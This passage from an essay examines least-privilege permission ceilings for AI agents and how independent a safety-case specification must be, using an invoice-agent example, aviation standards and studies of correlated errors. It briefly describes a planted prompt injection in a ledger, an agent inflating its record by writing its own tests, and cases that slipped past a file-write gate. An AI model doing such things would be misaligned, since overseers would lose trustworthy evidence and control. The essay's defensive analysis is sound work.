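T is what the template allows, U is what the person or system starting the task may do, S is what the agent's service may do, and O is what the owners of the data and the organisation's policy allow. The agent can act only within these limits and can't negotiate broader ones while it works. Broader access requires a newly authorised task.

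The intersection corrects some drift automatically. If a support clerk loses access to a region's customers, U shrinks, and the clerk's next task can't reach them even though nobody edited the template. If a developer gives the agent's service a refund permission, S grows, but the ceiling stays the same because T still doesn't include refunds. However, the intersection can't help if all four sets are too broad.

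The ceiling can also fall during a task, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Its example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night. At first, the agent is also allowed to open a support case with the processor. The report contains protected data, so the system withdraws that permission before releasing the report to the agent. A ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The system blocks the agent's attempt to do so, though the ceiling allowed it when the task began. The permission can return only in a new task.

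The system uses logs from these tasks in what Silverlock calls the Grant Review Loop. If a permission goes unused in many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If the same request is repeatedly refused in runs that fail, and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the request, the system proposes adding the permission. A policy owner decides whether to approve each proposal, and approved changes apply only to future tasks.

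This approach uses derived information without letting it set the rules. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals prove very little by themselves, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. An unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. Because changes apply only to future tasks, a manipulated agent can't widen its permissions for the current task, even if it persuades the reviewer. But a bad approval would still affect every later task that uses the template.

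*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* treats repeated requests differently. It proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it temporarily acquire more within limits set by its owner. Repeated requests use up a limited budget faster. Persistent demand can still prompt the owner to consider a larger baseline, but the agent can't enlarge it just by asking often.

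Cloudflare's article describes an architecture but doesn't measure how often that architecture blocks attacks or legitimate work. The controls share one source of policy, so a wrong template causes errors in both the tool checks and the network checks. Silverlock also considers agents that serve several people with different permissions an unsolved problem. The article ends with advice to scope a first agent's access from its observed behaviour. A team that did this without checking the result against the agent's purpose would start with derived rules.

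### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Some agents change between releases, or even during a task, by storing memories, acquiring skills or passing work to other agents. Zhang and Zhang ask when permission given to an earlier version should still apply. They ask separately whether the agent is still the one the user approved and, if so, how much it may do. Comparing tool lists tends to merge these two questions.

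In their design, a user's grant fixes three things:

- B, a ceiling on the effects the agent may ever cause under this grant.
- P₀, the permissions it starts with, where P₀ ⊆ B.
- A list of the kinds of change that the grant can survive. (They call it a transition envelope, which is different from the permission envelope.)

If a change of any other kind occurs, an outside monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is harmless. As long as the grant survives, the agent's permissions at time *t* are

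P*ₜ* = P*ₜ*ᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where P*ₜ*ᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set the system proposes. The system can reduce permissions at any time. It can add some only when specified evidence supports the addition, and no evidence can raise B. Only a new grant from the user can do that.

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent now decides to allow no refunds at first, but eventually to allow refunds of up to $50. B includes refunds up to $50, and P₀ includes no refunds. After staff have checked 200 of the agent's refund recommendations and found them sound, the system could allow refunds up to $20, and later $50. Even a perfect record wouldn't get the agent permission for a $60 refund, because that is outside B.

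The ceiling matters because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success. If it can write the tests it passes, or choose easy cases, a good record doesn't make it safe to trust. Zhang and Zhang therefore argue that such evidence can reduce unnecessary access in ordinary use, but B remains the only limit on an attacker. A tighter guarantee needs evidence the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh approval. In the refund example, staff should therefore choose which recommendations to check.

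They prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if certain conditions hold. Let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor believes action *a* will have, and Eff(*a*) the effects it really has. The monitor allows the action only if Req(*a*) ⊆ P*ₜ*, so

Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ P*ₜ* ⊆ B

The first step is an assumption, and it fails when a tool keeps its name but changes its effect. If the email tool began secretly copying each message to another server, Eff would include the copy but Req would not. The proof also assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any agent it delegates to stays within a ceiling the user set.

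Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that may make an old grant unsuitable. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions, skills or stored memory | The company switches to a new model | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the grant covers such a change |
| Tools, credentials or network access | A developer adds the refund tool | Recalculate the permissions, and reduce them or ask for a new grant |
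| Delegation | The agent passes translations to a second agent | Give the second agent fewer permissions, tied to its part of the job |
| The task or its phase | The agent moves from drafting a reply to sending it | Use separate permissions for each phase |
| The source of its instructions | Text from a customer's email enters its long-term memory | Track the text's origin, and review before high-impact actions |
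| Enforcement | Someone loosens the sandbox or the approval policy | Block actions until someone outside the agent's control approves the change |

Comparing tool lists reveals only some of these changes. When the agent goes from drafting to sending, its code, model and tools stay the same, but a mistake now reaches the customer. A list can also change harmlessly, for example when a supplier fixes a bug. Suspending the grant at every difference would stop a lot of useful work, but checking only the tool list would miss the new model and the stored email.

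The proposal has no experimental results yet. Zhang and Zhang suggest running the same tasks before and after controlled changes and measuring how often old grants survive, the changed agent exceeds its original limits, harmless changes suspend it, and users have to approve it again. The last two rates could determine whether the design is practical, since an agent that stops after every update would soon get a very permissive list of allowed changes.

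The design also lets the user choose the ceiling, B. A ceiling that was right in January can be too high in June if the company has since reserved disputed bills for its staff, and the monitor cannot detect that change. However, a grant can limit the number of protected actions. When the agent reaches that limit, the owner has to issue a new grant and can check whether the agent's purpose is still the same.

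## How independent must the specification be for a safety case to rest on it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of petrochemical plants, for example, have to submit one to their regulator (Sujan, 2016). Sujan also cites studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. An independent specification can be part of the evidence in an AI agent's safety case. How much it adds depends on whether its author could have noticed the developers' mistakes.

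### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Let S be the set of actions that the written specification allows. A short case for the invoice agent could make four claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The owner has authorised everything the specification allows (S ⊆ A) | The head of billing's list of possible harms, and her reason for each rule |
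| The enforced rules allow nothing beyond the specification (P ⊆ S) | A containment check, and attempts at forbidden but harmless actions on the deployed agent |
| The agent can't act except through the enforcement point | An inventory of its credentials and network routes, and attempts to get around the enforcement point |
| All of this stays true as the agent changes | A comparison at every release, and records of the owner's decisions |

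The argument is a chain. If the agent can act only through the enforcement point, everything it does is in P. If the rules match the specification, everything in P is also in S, and if the owner authorised everything in S, then

actions taken ⊆ P ⊆ S ⊆ A.

Now suppose the company generated the specification from the agent's code. The containment check and the attempts to get around the enforcement point are as convincing as before. But the claim that S ⊆ A is no longer supported, because the generator would have produced the same file even if the owner had forbidden refunds. The release comparison also shows little if the company regenerates the specification for each release.

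The gap is easy to overlook because the company still has a document called a specification and a containment check that passed. To notice it, a reader would have to ask where the specification came from. If a reviewer who knows the agent's purpose has corrected the generated rules, the evidence for S ⊆ A is that reviewer's judgement.

### The Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

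On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet's safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that proper work on that safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

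BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Haddon-Cave report says those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many. These hazards included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

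Like a long activity log, the Nimrod's thirty years of flying showed what the aircraft had survived, but they were weak evidence about whether fuel could reach a pipe at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because they were written to argue that a platform was safe instead of to examine what might make it unsafe. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" for that reason. AISI made a milder version of the mistake in its cybersecurity tests when it kept its judgement, formed on earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

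Besides the assumption of safety, the review lists rushed work, budget cuts, poor supervision and an inexperienced project manager as causes, so it can't show what careful people who made the same assumption would have found. But it does show that a separate company's signature provides little assurance if nobody there has examined the evidence.

### Independence of what?

QinetiQ was independent in that it was a different company. This is one of several kinds of independence, and each protects against a different kind of common-cause failure, in which a single fault or mistaken belief defeats two safeguards at once.

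| Independence of | For the invoice agent | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer of the refund tool doesn't write the rule on refunds | One person's slip or misunderstanding appearing in both |
| Information | The author works from the agent's purpose and possible harms, without reading the rules off the code | The code's behaviour becoming the standard for judging it |
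| Tools | The program that checks the rules isn't the one that generated them | A bug or blind spot in one program |
| Organisation | The author doesn't report to the manager who wants the release out | Pressure to approve |

A company can have one of these without the others. The FAA was a separate organisation from Boeing, but it certified MCAS based on documents that Boeing had not updated.

Two long-established safety standards divide the requirements differently. DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant. Both come from industries that have had to decide how much independence is worth the expense, though neither applies to an invoice agent.

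| Independence of | DO-178C | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | For many checks on critical software, someone other than the developer of an item must verify it | Someone independent of the work must assess whether the system is safe |
| Information | Tests must come from the requirements | Safety requirements must come from an analysis of hazards and risks |
| Tools | A developer must qualify a tool before relying on its unchecked output | Developers must justify relying on tools whose errors could affect safety |
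| Organisation | Doesn't require a separate company; quality assurance staff need the authority to get problems corrected | Requires a separate department or organisation for the most critical systems |

DO-178C is stricter when a failure could cause more harm. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence. At Level D, where the effect would be minor, 2 of the 26 objectives do.

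The rule about information is the most relevant to derived permission rules. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who works in software verification, warns about tools that analyse a program and generate tests from its structure. He says this use violates DO-178C and all other software standards, because the tests may check what the code does instead of what it is supposed to do. Having a different engineer run the generator wouldn't fix this.

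Even specialists can find independence hard to define. In 2024 EUROCAE, a European body that publishes aviation standards, issued a paper to clarify what the word means in one objective of the companion standard on tools.

IEC 61508 ranks systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* says the assessor must be more independent at higher levels. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, and SIL 4 needs an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, the standard allows a choice but favours the stricter option when the design is new or complex or the team lacks experience with similar designs. Most AI agents would meet at least one of those conditions.

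An independent organisation can be a unit within the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers, according to Omron, which quotes the standard. A small firm may have to look outside the company even for an independent person. Intertek (2026) warns that adding independence late in a project causes delays. Intertek sells such assessments and has an interest in early bookings, but the point is plausible. An assessor who arrives after the rules are finished can object to them but can no longer write them from scratch.

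### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Standards can require people to work separately, but that doesn't guarantee they will make different mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, many software engineers hoped it would. Under N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million.

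Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

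Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the rates the researchers measured, this would have happened in about 127 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because the ones the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities. The students had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. The student with the most real-time programming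 experience, who had worked at two national laboratories, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

Writing separate versions still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that three of these programs voting were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, mostly written by people with under a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson write that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

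For permission rules, the experiment probably understates the problem. All 27 students worked from a specification that an earlier project had used and corrected, so they differed only in how they implemented it. If the invoice agent's developer and its rule author both take a request to "let the agent sort out billing problems" to include refunds, the code and the rules will agree and the containment check will pass, even if the requester didn't mean to allow them.

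### Why two reviewers miss the same hazards

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained mathematically why separate work produces shared failures. Their model uses a difficulty function, θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen author gets case x wrong. For any particular case, two authors who work independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all the cases gives

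P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is how often the two authors would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise the two authors fail together more often than the first term alone would give, even though they never influenced each other.

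Suppose two people review the invoice agent for hazards. Nine in ten hazards are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 2% of those. The rest are hard to spot, and each reviewer misses 82% of them.

| Type of hazard | Share of all hazards | One reviewer misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.24% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.76% |

Each reviewer misses 10% of hazards overall, and the pair together miss 6.76%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The variance, 0.0576, accounts for the difference. When the first reviewer misses a hazard, it is usually a hard one, so the second reviewer has a 67.6% chance of missing it too.

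The overlap between two reviews can also falsely reassure a team. Suppose an agent has 100 hazards, two reviewers each find about 90, and about 87 of these appear on both lists. A standard way to estimate the total number of hazards is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap. This method assumes the reviews are independent, and here it gives 90 × 90 ÷ 87, or about 93. The reviewers have together found about 93, so the team would conclude that none were left, when about seven remained.

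A safety case therefore can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards without evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability the most demanding systems need. The alternative is to test the safeguards together, but the number of tests needed grows quickly with the reliability required. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. By the same ratio, showing at most one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million.

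### Reviewers who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's two authors are drawn from the same population and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if a project makes them use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if the cases that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other, and then the pair does better than independence predicts. In the invoice example, each reviewer could still miss 82% of a hard tenth of the hazards and 2% of the rest, but the two hard tenths could differ:

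| Overlap between the hazards that are hard for each reviewer | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| The same hazards | 6.76% |
| Half in common | 3.56% |
| None in common | 0.36% |

None of the reviewers got any better at the job. The improvement comes entirely from giving them different blind spots.

For permission rules, one reviewer could start from the harms the company fears and ask which tools could cause them, while the other goes through a generated inventory of capabilities and asks what each could do. The first reviewer might never think of a leftover debugging command that prints the agent's passwords, but the inventory should list it. The second might pass over the email tool as harmless, while the first might ask what happens when a couple divorces and the bill still goes to their shared address.

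The size of the improvement in a real project is uncertain. Littlewood and colleagues write that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A different method can also be worse overall. If the second reviewer's method missed 70% of hazards, the pair would miss 7% even with no correlation, slightly more than two reviewers using the first method would miss.

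### When language models write both the code and the rules

Producing a second version of a program used to cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are now experimenting with generating many from one specification. A company could as easily have one model write the invoice agent, another write its permission rules and a third review them.

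The models may share blind spots, though. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Permission rules differ from exam questions, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to them.

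*Trust Is Not a Score* comes closer to the case of permissions because it tests a gate that decides whether a coding agent may write to a file. The gate's author built 87 harmful cases, found that seven got through, and improved the gate until none did. Then GPT-5.5 wrote new cases. It came from a different vendor than the model that had helped build the first tests. It received the declared policy and a public description of what the gate had to check, but it worked in an empty directory and did not see the gate or the earlier cases.

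The gate let through 35 of the 79 new harmful cases. Some of these don't count against it, such as fake passwords that it ignores by design. Of the 62 cases it was supposed to handle, it missed 16, or 26%. Seven of the misses were credentials in forms it didn't recognise, such as those embedded in a database URL, and eight were ways to stop a project's tests from running, such as renaming a test class.

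The same gate thus went from missing nothing to missing a quarter, depending on who wrote the test. The comparison can't show which kind of independence made the difference, because the author, the author's knowledge of the gate and the model all changed together. It also took little effort, so a team that generates rules with one model has little excuse not to have another write test cases blind.

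Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. In another part of the study, two separate sessions of GPT-6 Sol labelled 72 attempted actions as allowed, blocked or needing review, and agreed on every one. The policy may have been clear, or the sessions may have misread it in the same way. The paper warns that a shared policy and model family can produce correlated errors.

Adding models also can't supply a limit that nobody wrote down, and unwritten limits were the main problem in Yang and colleagues' tests of permission checkers. In such cases, Eckhardt and Lee's θ, the probability that a model fails on a given case, is close to 1 for any model that reads only the request. If each model misses 90% of these cases, two models working independently both miss 81%, and five all miss 59%. Stating the limit reduces θ, as the scope statements did in those tests.

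AI developers have begun to publish safety arguments about their own models together with outside reviews. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. An internal team that had not written the report reviewed it, and so did METR, an independent evaluator, which accepted the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. An outside reviewer like METR is organisationally independent but usually depends on the developer for facts about how a model was trained and where it runs. An auditor hired to review the invoice agent's rules would have the same difficulty if they saw only the developers' summary.

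### Can an outsider write usable rules?

An author kept away from the implementation may write rules that nobody can enforce. "Staff must approve refunds to vulnerable customers" is a sensible limit, but no software can apply it if the customer database doesn't record who is vulnerable. The author may also leave a dangerous tool out of the rules because nobody mentioned it.

Experience in aviation and defence gives this objection some weight. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication catches mistakes in the requirements. According to a National Academies report, the US Air Force's independent verification teams found errors that everyone else would have overlooked, but the further a team was from the developers,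 the later its findings arrived.

Haddon-Cave complained that the consultants who wrote military safety cases had sometimes never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. At the RAF base where the Nimrods flew, very few of the people who operated and maintained them knew that the safety case existed. He recommended writing safety cases in-house, with a major role for maintainers and operators. He also supported independent oversight, and his review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment organisation, credits the authority with providing independent regulation and assurance.

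These two recommendations are compatible because knowing how a system works is different from accepting someone else's view that it is safe. The rule author needs the first, and can have it without the second. For the invoice agent, the company could divide the information like this:

| Share before the author starts | Hold back until the first draft is finished |
|---|---|
| The tools' names, arguments and effects | Rules generated from the code |
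| The facts that the enforcement point can look up, such as a customer's address | Logs of what the agent usually does |
| What the agent is for, and who relies on it | The developers' opinion of which permissions are safe |
| Past incidents and complaints | The results of earlier reviews |

The author and the developers share a vocabulary and interfaces but not conclusions. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, the blind author similarly knew the policy and the gate's task but not how the gate worked. Questions can go through a written channel, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where students emailed their questions and the researchers sent an answer to everyone only if the question had revealed a general flaw in the specification.

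The developers should review the first draft and raise objections. If they say the enforcement point can't look up a fact that a rule depends on, the author can reword the rule or have the fact recorded. If they object that the agent already does what a rule forbids, the author should ask the owner. Simply giving way would mean deriving the rule from the code, so the record should state why each rule changed.

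The shared vocabulary can still cause a common failure. If a tool's description leaves out an effect, the developers, the rule author and the containment check will all miss it. Someone has to test what the tools really do, for example by watching their network traffic.

The amount of separation required beyond this can depend on the possible harm, as it does in both standards. A colleague from billing could write the rules for an agent that only looks up invoices. If the agent could move large sums, the company would want an author outside the development manager's control and perhaps an assessor from another organisation. Even a two-person business can keep the information separate if the owner writes down what the agent must never do before she opens the rules her partner generated from the code.
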